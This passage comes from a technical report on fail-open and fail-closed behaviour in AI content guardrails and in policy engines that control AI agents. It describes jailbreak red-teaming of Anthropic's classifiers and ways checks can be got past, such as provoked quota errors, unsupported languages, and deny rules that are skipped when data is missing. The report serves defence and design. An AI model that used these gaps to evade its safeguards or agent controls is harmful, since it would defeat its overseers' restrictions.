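| The response passed | 200 | An ordinary finish reason |
| The filter did not run | 200 | An ordinary finish reason, and an error in content_filter_results |

An application that checks only the status and the finish reason would treat the last two cases alike. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error. The overview describes no setting that makes the filter fail closed, but an application can fail closed by discarding any response that contains the error.

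Bedrock customers can have a guardrail check text during a call to a model, or send text to the guardrail separately through an interface called ApplyGuardrail. A successful separate check returns one of two actions, NONE or GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED. AWS's documentation page *ApplyGuardrail* lists the errors a caller may receive instead, such as 500 for an internal fault, 503 when the service is unavailable and 429 when the customer has exceeded a quota.

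The calling application's code then determines what happens. If that code catches every error and carries on, the guardrail fails open. The quota error needs particular care because anyone who can send a lot of traffic may be able to cause it.

For checks during a model call, AWS describes what happens when the guardrail intervenes and when the evaluation succeeds, but not when the guardrail itself fails. Customers should test that case before relying on the guardrail.

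Software between an application and Bedrock can control whether requests go through when a guardrail check fails. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting applications, offers a gateway policy that calls ApplyGuardrail and waits up to five seconds by default. If the call fails or times out, the gateway rejects the request with status 503, unless an operator has turned on the "Fail Open" option, which lets the traffic through unmoderated.

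The Python guardrail library from Mend has the opposite default. When a check fails with an error, the request can continue, and the result contains execution_failed=True and enforcement_triggered=False. An application that reads only the second value cannot distinguish a failed check from harmless text. Mend calls this default "fail-safe", although it lets unchecked requests through. A strict setting raises the error instead, so the application can stop.

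| Product | Default when the check fails | Where to change it | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI content filter | Allow | In the application, by checking for the error | Status 200 with an error in content_filter_results |
| Bedrock ApplyGuardrail | The caller decides | In the application's error handling | An HTTP error and no verdict |
| MuleSoft's gateway policy | Deny | The "Fail Open" option | Status 503 |
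| Mend's library | Allow | raise_guardrail_errors | execution_failed=True |

The choice of product can therefore reverse the error setting without anyone at the site having considered it.

### Text outside a guardrail's limits

ApplyGuardrail reports how many characters the guardrail checked and how many the request contained, so an application can use a require rule that blocks a text unless the two numbers are equal. The rule needs exceptions, because developers can limit checking to part of a prompt. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests this for applications that need to evaluate only the user's input and not, for example, search results or the conversation history. According to the same page, guardrails also do not check reasoning content, in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

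AWS's InvokeGuardrailChecks has a "truncated" flag for personal-data results, but the response format in AWS's *Using the API* has no such flag for harmful content or for prompt attacks, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to many model providers, blocks a request if its personal-data result is truncated, according to LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*. Otherwise, it blocks any request with a score at or above a threshold, which defaults to 0.5. If a threshold is set to null, LiteLLM logs the scores for that check without ever blocking.

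Images have tighter limits. Bedrock's image filter is off until a customer enables it, and it accepts only PNG and JPEG files of up to 4 MB, at most 20 per request. The filter evaluates only the first 100 words of text in an image, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*. A scanned page can easily contain more, so an application that accepts scans could extract the text with a separate program and send all of it through the text filter.

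Language limits are harder to notice, because a guardrail can process every character and still misclassify the text. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages. Bedrock's content filters support English, French and Spanish in the Classic tier and about 80 languages in the Standard tier. AWS has tuned the filters for fewer than 20 of these 80 or so languages and has only tested them for the rest.

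Support also varies between the checks in a single guardrail. The Standard tier supports Amharic, Hausa and Zulu for denied topics, a feature that blocks subjects a customer specifies, but not for content filters. Word filters support only three languages. A customer who sees a guardrail block a denied topic in Zulu could wrongly conclude that its hate filter works in Zulu too.

Microsoft trained and tested Azure's text filters for the four harm categories in eight languages, and warns that quality might vary in others. The filtering system does not cover audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech.

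### Checking text as it appears

Chatbots usually display a response while the model is still generating it. A guardrail can check each piece before the user receives it, which slows the response, or check it afterward.

By default, Bedrock holds text back until the guardrail has checked it. In asynchronous mode, it sends each piece immediately and checks it in the background, so a user may read harmful text before the guardrail blocks what follows. This mode also cannot mask sensitive information, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*.

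NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, checks responses in chunks of 200 tokens (words or word fragments) by default. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* explains that larger chunks give the check more context but take longer to accumulate, which matters most if the toolkit withholds text until the check is complete. Another setting controls how many tokens carry over from the previous chunk, and NVIDIA warns that too small a value can cause missed detections. When a check blocks a response, the application receives an error with the code "content_blocked".

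A delay between detection and blocking caused a false alarm in Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a report that initially appeared to show a general way past the system. The classifier had correctly flagged the content, but an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterward.

### Constitutional Classifiers

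Anthropic built these classifiers to stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. A language model writes example prompts and responses for each kind, and other software translates and paraphrases them to add variety. Anthropic then trains the classifiers on the results. Listing permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, helps limit false refusals.

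The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. After every token, the response classifier estimated how likely the complete response was to be harmful, and stopped the response if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets harmful answers across a whole subject. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Apart from the false alarm, no report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though participants did extract some harmful information.

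The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so Anthropic trained improved classifiers. With them, the model refused more than 95% of attempts to get past its safeguards in automated tests, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype, not the improved version.

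Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that in further tests the earlier classifiers missed harmful text that had been altered. Their replacement, an "exchange classifier", judges each response together with its prompt, because a response can look harmless by itself.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so the researchers put a check that needs less compute in front of it. In the final system, this check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of values that the guarded model already computes while writing. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

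Checking after every token gives a classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens so that one unusual token would not get a whole response flagged. A moving average serves the same purpose when the probe is in use.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

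```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier and allowed the other 94.5% based on its low score alone. If the probe gives a harmful exchange a low score, the better classifier never checks it, so the probe's threshold has to be low. A low threshold is acceptable because the probe doesn't refuse anything itself.

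Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier pair | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
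| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear. The final system uses about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier alone needs.

The evidence on robustness is thinner. There was one discovery in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of the four. A second discovery would have raised it above the exchange classifier's 0.009. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028, above the earlier pair's 0.019. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed between some of the rounds. Experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took considerable effort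 and automated tools.

The paper contrasts the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first study. In its own comparison, however, the earlier design refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the apparent improvement did not come from the final design. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system scored real traffic without blocking it. That figure includes any requests that deserved refusal, so the rate of false refusals is lower.

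That average can be too low for some users. In a separate experiment, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so a chemist may get many more refusals than the average user.

Anthropic designed and ran these comparisons, although the British and American government AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI also attacked various versions of its systems. Cunningham and colleagues compare only Anthropic's systems, so their figures don't show how those systems rank against Azure's or Bedrock's filters. Those filters cover other kinds of harm, and ranking them all would require testing them on the same texts.

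### A third verdict for text the classifier cannot judge

A guardrail can also abstain, much as a mail gateway can quarantine a file that its scanner could not read. The simplest way is to set two thresholds and send anything that scores between them to a person or a stronger model. Anthropic's probe does a version of this when it passes an exchange to the second classifier.

AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* lists human review among the possible responses to a score, along with blocking, retrying and letting the text through. Whether review is worthwhile depends on its cost. The earlier comparison weighed the harm from an attack (H) against the cost of a false refusal (B). Adding R, the cost of a review that always reaches the right answer, gives these expected costs for a text that is harmful with probability p:

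```
allow:   p × H
block:   (1 − p) × B
review:  R
```

Review has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability that a text is harmful, lies between R/H and 1 − R/B. If the loss is 1 for a false refusal (B), 100 for a missed harmful text (H) and 0.2 for a review (R), that range runs from 0.2% to 80%. If R is greater than B, the range is empty and the guardrail should allow or block without review. This may explain why public chatbots usually refuse, while a bank might pay someone to examine a suspicious payment message.

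The calculation requires scores that behave like probabilities, and severity scores do not behave this way. A middling severity score can mean the classifier is sure the text is moderately offensive. Sending texts with middling scores to reviewers would therefore give them many that the classifier had already judged correctly.

Even good probabilities don't identify unfamiliar text, which may get a confident low score and fall below both thresholds. Finding it takes a separate check of whether the classifier is competent to judge the text at all:

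```
decision(x) = block    if s(x) ≥ t
              review   if the check failed, read only part of x,
                       or does not support the language of x
              allow    otherwise
```

The review line works like a require rule because a low score permits the text only if the guardrail ran, read all of the text and supports its language. Applications can already build much of this check from character counts, error codes and vendors' language lists. They also need a program to identify the language, and such programs make mistakes on short or mixed-language texts.

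Out-of-distribution detection is a more general way to test for unfamiliar input. One approach compares a model's internal representation of a text with those of its training examples and flags the text if it is too far from them. This can catch oddities that no list of languages covers. But the distance cutoff is another threshold that can produce misses and false alarms, and the model can still give the wrong score to a text that closely resembles its training data.

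The main objection to abstaining is that it penalises people whose language or work is unusual. Suppose 1% of the million daily requests are in unsupported languages and are no more likely to be hostile than the rest. Reviewers who know those languages would have to read 10,000 texts a day to find about one hostile request, which would take 167 hours at a minute each.

Refusing all 10,000 would be cheaper, but it would shut out people who use Amharic, Hausa or Zulu, each of which has tens of millions of speakers. Rephrasing their questions would not help them. A site could instead translate such texts and classify the translations, though a translation might lose the harmful meaning. It could also accept general questions in every language and abstain only where missing a harmful text could do great damage, such as on the weapons questions that Anthropic's classifiers cover.

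Repeated checks make a guardrail more likely to stop a harmless task. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) notes that agents often take dozens of steps for a single request. If a guardrail wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless steps and the errors are independent, it will stop about 5% of harmless 50-step tasks at least once.

Unusual text can also resemble a classifier's training data. Müller (2025), a customer writing on Microsoft's support forum, reported that Azure's filter was blocking transcripts of clinical psychology sessions under its self-harm category. The users were licensed clinicians, and the patients had consented. Such transcripts may well discuss self-harm, so the filter could have identified the subject correctly and still blocked a record the clinicians had to keep.

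Sending those transcripts to an outside reviewer would disclose confidential sessions. The clinicians already have permission to read them, so they could review any warnings themselves. A check that only returns a score would allow this because it leaves the text in place.

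## How Cedar, Open Policy Agent and XACML treat a rule that cannot be evaluated

A classifier can score any text, but a policy engine sometimes cannot evaluate a rule. For example, a rule might depend on the user's department, and the request might not include it. XACML, Cedar and Open Policy Agent each handle this case differently.

All three handle access decisions for other software, such as whether a user may open a file. This lets people write, update and audit policies separately from the application's code, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

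XACML is a standard from the OASIS consortium, and its policies are XML documents. Cedar is an open-source policy language from AWS, which also uses it to control AI agents in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose open-source engine with its own policy language, Rego. Policies in all three refer to attributes, which are facts about a user, a resource or a request.

### XACML's four results

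OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) separates the engine that makes a decision from the software that carries it out, which it calls the policy enforcement point. The engine returns one of four results:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Permit | The policies allow the request. |
| Deny | The policies refuse the request. |
| NotApplicable | No policy applies to the request. |
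| Indeterminate | The engine could not reach a decision, for instance because data was missing. |

The draft of version 4.0 from OASIS keeps all four.

A missing attribute does not always produce Indeterminate. Each reference to an attribute has a setting called MustBePresent, which is false by default. When it is false, the engine treats the missing attribute as an empty set of values, so a test for a particular value returns false. The parser in the mail example did the same when it treated an unreadable subject line as empty.

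If the policy author sets MustBePresent to true, a missing attribute produces Indeterminate. The engine can list the attributes it needs, and the application can add them and ask again. If the engine extracts a value from an XML document and cannot convert it to the expected type, such as a date, the result is also Indeterminate, regardless of MustBePresent.

If a rule applies only when several attributes match and one of them clearly does not, the rule is NotApplicable even if errors prevented the engine from checking the others.

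When several XACML rules apply, a combining algorithm turns their results into one. Under deny-overrides, the result is Deny if any rule returns Deny. If none does, but a rule that failed could have, the result is Indeterminate, even if another rule returned Permit. If only allow rules fail and no rule returns Deny, a Permit from another allow rule is enough to make the result Permit.

The enforcement point then has to act on the result. A deny-biased enforcement point allows access only on Permit, and a permit-biased one refuses access only on Deny. With one deny rule and one allow rule, the outcomes are:

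| Deny rule | Allow rule | Combined result | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Any result | Deny | Refuse | Refuse |
| Indeterminate | Any result | Indeterminate | Refuse | **Allow** |
| NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Allow | Allow |
| NotApplicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Refuse | **Allow** |
| NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Refuse | **Allow** |

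Each XACML bias sets the error behaviour and the default action together. A deny-biased enforcement point fails closed and denies by default, while a permit-biased one fails open and allows by default. The standard also describes a base enforcement point but does not define how it behaves on NotApplicable or Indeterminate, so a developer could build one that denies on Indeterminate and allows on NotApplicable.

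Refusing requests on Indeterminate helps only if that result reaches the enforcement point. Another combining algorithm, permit-unless-deny, returns Permit unless some rule returns Deny. If the only deny rule cannot be evaluated, the engine returns Permit instead of Indeterminate, and even a deny-biased enforcement point lets the request through.

A deny rule can also fail after its condition has matched. XACML rules can carry obligations, which are tasks for the enforcement point, such as notifying someone. If a deny rule requires a message to the user's manager and the engine cannot compute the manager's address, the whole rule becomes Indeterminate. A permit-biased enforcement point would then allow the request, even though it met the rule's condition for denial.

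### Cedar skips a policy that fails

Cedar has permit policies, which are allow rules, and forbid policies, which are deny rules. Its decision is:

```
decision = allow   if at least one permit policy is true
                   and no forbid policy is true
           deny    otherwise
```

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that reading a missing attribute raises an error. The designers considered returning null, a placeholder for missing data, but decided not to repeat what they called a "billion dollar mistake".

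*How We Built Cedar* (2024) confirms that Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error and decides the request using the others. The response lists the error separately from the decision, so an application that reads only "allow" or "deny" will miss it.

Skipping a permit policy removes a reason to allow a request, so at worst Cedar refuses someone who should have access. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes a policy that allows logins from the main site, or from anywhere by an emergency account, but the attribute that identifies the account is misspelled. Logins from the main site still work because Cedar stops evaluating an "or" once the first half is true. The misspelling causes an error only when someone needs the emergency account, and Cedar then refuses the login.

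Skipping a forbid policy can allow a request that the policy should have blocked. In another example from One Cloud Please, one policy permits connections to every endpoint, and a second forbids connections to the administrators' endpoint unless a field shows that the request came through the administrators' network. For all other requests, the application leaves the field out instead of setting it to false. The forbid policy therefore cannot be evaluated for exactly the requests it should stop, so Cedar skips it and allows them.

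Cedar's developers intended this behaviour and test for it. The test in version 4.11.0 of Cedar's source code starts with a policy that permits everything, then adds a forbid policy that reads a missing value. The expected decision is still Allow. It changes to Deny only after the test adds a forbid policy with no condition.

Cedar's developers have also proved several properties of its design using Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One is that Cedar denies a request if any forbid policy evaluates to true. A forbid policy that hits an error never evaluates to true, so Cedar can still allow the request without violating this property.

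### Why skip errors, and how a schema helps

According to a comment in the source code, Cedar's developers debated other ways of handling errors, but the comment doesn't explain their choice. One likely reason is that they wanted to contain faults. Cedar's security documentation states that evaluating one policy cannot affect the evaluation of another. If any error led to a refusal, one faulty policy that covered every user could block the whole application, much as a faulty configuration file took down Cloudflare's customers.

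This argument is convincing for permit policies, because skipping a faulty one affects only the people who rely on it. It is weaker for forbid policies, because skipping one keeps the application available by not enforcing a restriction that someone wanted.

An application can restore the restriction itself. One Cloud Please suggests overriding an allow decision when the response contains errors. Overriding it for every error would also refuse requests when an irrelevant permit policy fails. Since Cedar identifies the policies that failed, the application can be more selective:

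```
final decision = deny    if Cedar's decision is deny
                 deny    if any policy that failed is a forbid policy
                 allow   otherwise
```

This gives the same outcome as XACML's deny-overrides with a deny-biased enforcement point.

Cedar's recommended approach is to prevent the errors by checking policies against a schema before anyone uses them. A developer writes the schema, which lists the types of users, resources and actions, each type's attributes, and which attributes are optional. A validator then detects misspelled attributes, comparisons between the wrong types, and policies that read an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. It would have caught both of One Cloud Please's mistakes.

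Cutler and colleagues describe validated policies as "(mostly) error-free". They proved that a validated policy will evaluate to a result if the application's data also follows the schema and all the entities that the policy and request refer to exist. The policy can still fail if, for example, the schema makes the department mandatory but the application doesn't send it.

Validation can also replace an error with a wrong non-match. Suppose the validator rejects a forbid policy because the department is optional. The author can add the existence check in two ways:

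| Repaired policy | Result when the department is missing |
|---|---|
| Forbid when the user has a department and it is not finance | False, so the policy does not block |
| Forbid unless the user has a department and it is finance | True, so the policy blocks |

Both pass validation and neither raises an error. The first is the more natural repair, since it only adds a check to the front of the existing condition. But it still lets the same request through, and it removes the error that would have revealed the problem. The second works as a require rule.

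Cedar accepts references to unknown users and groups in some operations without an error, so that applications have to supply less data. For example, a test for group membership returns false unless the application has supplied the membership. In the paper's sample application, one policy permits any user to create a task list and another forbids interns from doing so. If the application omitted an intern's group, the forbid policy would return false and the intern could create a list.

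### Undefined values in Open Policy Agent

If a Rego policy reads a missing field, the result is undefined, which is neither true nor false. A rule with an undefined condition produces no result, and evaluation continues without an error.

An application that asks for the value of "allow" could therefore get no answer. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* recommends using the "default" keyword to make the rule false when nothing else sets its value. In its example, the input has no "admin" field, and the path is a text string where the policy expects a list. Neither problem raises an error, and the decision is false.

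Rego also treats a failed call to a built-in function as undefined. For example, if a function that expects text receives a number, the call has no result and evaluation continues. The caller can turn on an option for strict built-in errors, so that such a failure stops evaluation and returns an error. The application then has to treat that error as a refusal. The option does not affect missing fields, because Rego does not count them as errors.

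A default of false is safe for an "allow" rule because access is refused when the rule has no result. The same default on a "deny" rule can let the request through. Rego attaches no special meaning to either name, so policy writers often write both rules and combine them themselves, for example by allowing a request if "deny" is not true. If missing data leaves "deny" undefined, the request passes that test, and it still passes if "deny" defaults to false.

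Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* describes tests of these behaviours. Doyensec, a security company, built the test framework with funding from Teleport, which makes access-control software. Rego failed a test that required deny rules to work despite runtime errors. It also failed tests involving undefined values in allow and deny rules, and negation of undefined values. Cedar passed the tests of undefined values. Its failure on the runtime-error test was predicted rather than measured, but the prediction agrees with Cedar's documentation.

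An engine fails one of these tests when it does not do what the testers expected, even if its developers intended that behavior. One of the four engines was Teleport's own, and the testers discourage using the framework to compare engines. The results are more useful as a list of cases to check than as a ranking.

### A request with no department

Suppose a company has two rules for its expense reports. The allow rule lets any employee read them, and the deny rule is "deny if the department is not finance". An employee whose record has no department asks to read a report. The company presumably wants to refuse, since nothing shows that this person works in finance.

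In Cedar and Rego, an author might write the deny rule like this:

```
Cedar:   forbid (principal, action, resource)
         when { principal.department != "finance" };

Rego:    deny if input.department != "finance"
```

An XACML rule can express the condition as the negation of "the department is finance". When MustBePresent has its default value of false and the department is missing, the inner test returns false, so the negation returns true and the rule denies the request.

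Cedar raises an error on the comparison and skips the policy. In Rego the comparison is undefined, so `deny` is undefined too. Another way to write the condition in Rego, `not input.department == "finance"`, means the same in English but gives a different result, because `not` turns an undefined comparison into true.

The XACML entries in the table are for deny-overrides with a deny-biased enforcement point. The Open Policy Agent entries are for a policy where "allow" defaults to false and the allow rule applies only if "deny" is not true.

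| Language | How the deny rule tests the department | Deny rule's result | Decision without the allow rule | Decision with the allow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | Negated match, MustBePresent false | Deny | Refuse | Refuse |
| XACML | Negated match, MustBePresent true | Indeterminate | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cedar | Forbid when not equal to finance | Error, skipped | Refuse | **Allow** |
| Cedar | Forbid unless present and equal to finance | True | Refuse | Refuse |
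| Open Policy Agent | "Not equal to finance" | Undefined | Refuse | **Allow** |
| Open Policy Agent | "Not (equal to finance)" | True | Refuse | Refuse |

XACML does well here partly because of how the deny rule is worded. If the rule had listed the departments to refuse, such as sales and legal, the missing department would have matched none of them. With MustBePresent at its default, the rule would be NotApplicable and the allow rule would let the employee in. A permit-biased enforcement point would also grant access in the second row.

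Every configuration in the table denies by default, and each refuses the request if the allow rule is removed. Once the allow rule matches, the default no longer applies. A system with broad allow rules and a few exceptions therefore behaves much like one that allows by default, and if an exception wrongly fails to match, the request is allowed.

The company could avoid the problem by replacing both rules with "allow if the department is finance". A missing department would then lead to a refusal in all three languages, whether the engine treated it as false, undefined or an error. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission, applied to a single rule.

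Adding the department condition to every permit policy is harder in a large system. If 50 permit policies written by different teams cover the company's financial records, the change takes 50 edits, and every new policy needs the condition too. Cutler and colleagues present forbid policies as a way to enforce universal restrictions, whatever the permit policies allow. One forbid policy would cover all the permit policies, but it would also be a single point of failure. It is safer to keep the forbid policy and write it as a require rule, which blocks unless the department is present and correct.

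Policy authors can find such mistakes by testing each deny rule with each of its attributes missing in turn. A rule that depends on three attributes needs three extra tests, plus one for each value that could arrive in the wrong form.

### Cerbos

According to Cerbos, its policy engine refuses a request if no policy exists for the resource or no rule grants access, and it never returns an equivalent of XACML's NotApplicable as its final result.

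This doesn't resolve the example of the missing department, because a broad allow rule does grant access there. A Cerbos deny rule matches only if its condition evaluates to true, and Cerbos's description of request evaluation doesn't cover conditions that fail with an error. If the engine treats the error as a non-match, the broad allow rule will let the request through. This behavior is worth testing before relying on a deny rule that reads optional data.

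Cerbos also combines rules differently for people with several roles. Within one role, a deny rule overrides an allow rule, but an allow from any role is enough to grant access. If one rule allows managers to read a report and another denies it to contractors, someone who holds both roles could therefore read it, even if the deny rule is evaluated without error. Cerbos explains that this keeps administrators from losing access because they also hold a less privileged role. A restriction meant for everyone has to cover every role a person might hold.

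Cerbos offers role policies, which list the actions a role may perform and deny it all others. They can narrow the access that other policies grant but cannot add to it, so if an author forgets to list an action, people with only that role cannot perform it.

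## Policy engines for AI agents: agentgateway and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

A policy engine for AI agents intercepts each request an agent makes, such as a prompt to a language model or a call to a tool that sends email, and checks it against written rules. The rules can refer to facts such as the tool's name, the user's identity or the number of calls the agent has made. If one of these facts is missing, a rule that depends on it may have no true-or-false result, as can also happen in Cedar and Open Policy Agent.

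In both agentgateway and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a deny rule that reads missing data does not block the request, although Microsoft has a firm policy of denying on errors. Neither project's documentation describes anyone exploiting this. According to OpenCVE's *Omnigent Guardrail policy bypass* (2026), a related flaw in another agent framework, Omnigent, caused policies to abstain and so allow a command, until version 0.3.0 fixed it.

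### How agentgateway reaches a decision

Agentgateway is open-source software that sits between clients and the services they use, including websites, language models and tool servers. Operators write its rules in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions such as "the request's path equals this value". agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* gives the order of evaluation. The first line that applies decides the request:

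```
decision(x) = allow   if there are no rules
              deny    if any deny rule is true
              deny    if any require rule is not true
              allow   if any allow rule is true
              deny    if there are allow rules but none is true
              allow   otherwise
```

Operators set the default action indirectly, through the types of rules they write. A configuration with only deny and require rules allows requests by default, and adding one allow rule makes it deny by default. Deleting the last allow rule to withdraw a permission therefore opens the gateway to every request that the remaining rules do not block, which operators may not expect.

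If agentgateway cannot evaluate an expression, it treats the result as false. The effect depends on the type of rule:

| Rule that cannot be evaluated | Effect |
|---|---|
| Deny | **Does not block the request** |
| Allow | Does not permit the request |
| Require | Blocks the request |

The documentation labels the deny case "fail-open" and the require case "fail-closed", so this gateway has no single error setting. The allow case is usually safe too, because having an allow rule makes the gateway deny by default, and the request gets through only if another allow rule matches.

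### A token with no audience

The documentation illustrates this with a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed token that carries facts about the caller, known as claims. The audience claim, `aud`, names the service that the token is for. An operator who wants to accept only tokens meant for "my-service" could write either of these rules:

```
deny:      jwt.aud != "my-service"
require:   jwt.aud == "my-service"
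```

They sound equivalent. If the rule is the only one in the configuration, the results are:

| Audience in the token | Deny rule | Require rule |
|---|---|---|
| "my-service" | False, so allow | True, so allow |
| Another service | True, so deny | False, so deny |
| Missing | Error treated as false, so **allow** | Error treated as false, so deny |

A test with one correct token and one incorrect token would not reveal the difference. Only a request without the claim does.

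How often that happens depends on authentication, which runs before the rules. In the setup described in agentgateway's *Authorization*, the gateway refuses a request with a missing or malformed token at this stage, but a request whose valid token lacks the relevant claim still reaches the rules. Authentication can also be optional. In an example in agentgateway's *MCP authorization*, requests with no token reach the rules, which let anyone use one group of tools but only administrators use another.

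The authorization guide recommends require rules over deny rules for most purposes, because a deny rule that depends on a missing claim can end up "silently allowing requests you intended to block". Operators who need a deny rule should base it on something every request has, such as the path.

CEL's `has()` function tests whether a claim is present. A require rule with the condition "the group claim is present and equals eng" blocks a request without the claim. Adding the same presence check to the start of a deny rule does not help, because the condition is false when the claim is missing, so the rule does not block the request. The first Cedar repair in the previous section failed for the same reason.

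An upgrade can also change the effect of rules that depend on how errors are handled. According to agentgateway's version 1.0 release notes, the expression `has(jwt)` used to succeed when there was no token, and now it fails. An "or" condition is now true if one half is true, even if the other half cannot be evaluated. Previously, the entire expression failed. A deny rule with two alternatives should therefore block in more cases. The notes advise operators to check their existing expressions.

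### What changed in the documentation during 2026

The March 2026 version of agentgateway's *HTTP authorization* described only allow and deny rules and had no warning about expressions that cannot be evaluated. Its order of evaluation ended with "Otherwise, the request is denied." By September, agentgateway had added require rules, the warning and the example of the missing audience.

If a configuration contains only deny rules, the gateway refuses any request that no rule matches according to the March description, but allows it according to the later one. It is unclear whether the developers changed the software or corrected an incomplete description. Either way, an operator who wrote deny rules in March and relied on the final "otherwise" may now have a gateway that allows by default. The operator can check this by sending a harmless request that no rule matches.

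### When a require rule blocks too much

A mistake in a require rule can stop all traffic. The authorization guide gives the example of a rule that accepts only requests from certain network addresses. If the gateway is behind a load balancer, it may read the load balancer's address instead of the client's, and the rule then never matches.

Another mistake is to write rules about tokens without configuring token authentication. No expression that refers to a token can then match, so the gateway denies all traffic, even though it reports the policy as accepted and attached. The guide describes this outcome for policies in general, but by the documented order of evaluation it applies only to allow and require rules. A policy made up entirely of deny rules about tokens would let all traffic through and show the same status. An operator would notice blocked traffic within minutes but might never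 notice that the deny rules weren't working.

### Rules for tool calls

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. Agentgateway has a separate kind of policy for MCP traffic, which can test a tool's name and the server that provides it. When a client requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policy does not allow.

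These policies cannot test a tool's arguments, such as the recipient of an email, because the gateway has not set the variable that holds them when the rules run. If MCP rules treat errors as the other rules do, a deny rule on an argument would never block anything. Agentgateway instead directs operators to a route policy, which can read the arguments.

Some operators let an external authorization service decide whether to allow a request. Since version 1.0, agentgateway has rejected requests if that service is misconfigured or unreachable. However, it can allow a request when a single deny rule lacks the data it needs.

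### Microsoft's decision to deny on errors

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an open-source set of packages for controlling agents. The toolkit's policy engine, Agent OS, intercepts each action before it runs. According to Microsoft, the engine adds less than a tenth of a millisecond of delay in 99% of cases. Users can write rules in YAML (a plain-text configuration format), Rego or Cedar.

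As described in the first section of this report, Microsoft decided on 10 April 2026 to deny whenever evaluation fails unexpectedly, with no option to switch this off. In its record of the decision, Microsoft concedes that failing open is simpler and avoids wrongful denials. Its main objection is that an attacker who could provoke an evaluation error, for instance by exhausting the engine's resources, would get past every rule at once. In a system shared by several organisations, one way of provoking such errors could undermine the controls for all of them.

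The decision also covers faults that no attacker caused, such as a misconfigured backend. Cloudflare, by contrast, now decides case by case. An agent that stops working for an hour is usually less disruptive than a large part of the web going down, so a uniform rule is less risky for Microsoft.

### The draft specification of May 2026

Five weeks later, Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) set out how the engine must behave in each of its five programming languages. Each rule in this draft tests one field, such as the tool's name, against one value. Rules have priorities, and the first one that matches decides:

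```
decision(x) = the action of the highest-priority rule that is true
              otherwise, the result of the first backend that reports no error
              otherwise, the default action

              deny, if an unhandled exception interrupts any of these steps
```

A backend here is an external policy engine, such as Open Policy Agent, that the toolkit consults when none of its own rules match.

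Section 16 of the draft repeats the April decision, but other sections prevent most ordinary problems from becoming exceptions. Under section 5.2, a condition on a missing field is false, and the missing field "MUST NOT cause an error or exception". If a field has the wrong type, such as text where the rule compares numbers, each implementation can choose what to do as long as it raises no unhandled exception. The engine must also reject an invalid blocklist pattern when someone creates the policy, before it evaluates any action.

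Missing data is probably the most common reason a rule doesn't work as intended, and here it causes the rule not to match. The default action under section 3.2 is to allow, so a deny rule whose field is missing lets the action through unless another rule or a backend stops it. Section 16 never applies in this case. The first table of this report shows this combination in bold.

### Which default applies

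Changing the default to deny in one file may not be enough, because policies can be spread over several files and only one file's default applies. Under the draft, the engine uses the default from the first file if it loads a plain list of files, or from the most specific folder if it looks for policies folder by folder.

The second method can undo a strict default. Suppose a company sets the default to deny in its top folder, and a team adds a file with two rules and no default to a subfolder. If a file doesn't set a default, it is allow, so on a literal reading of the draft, the team's folder now allows by default.

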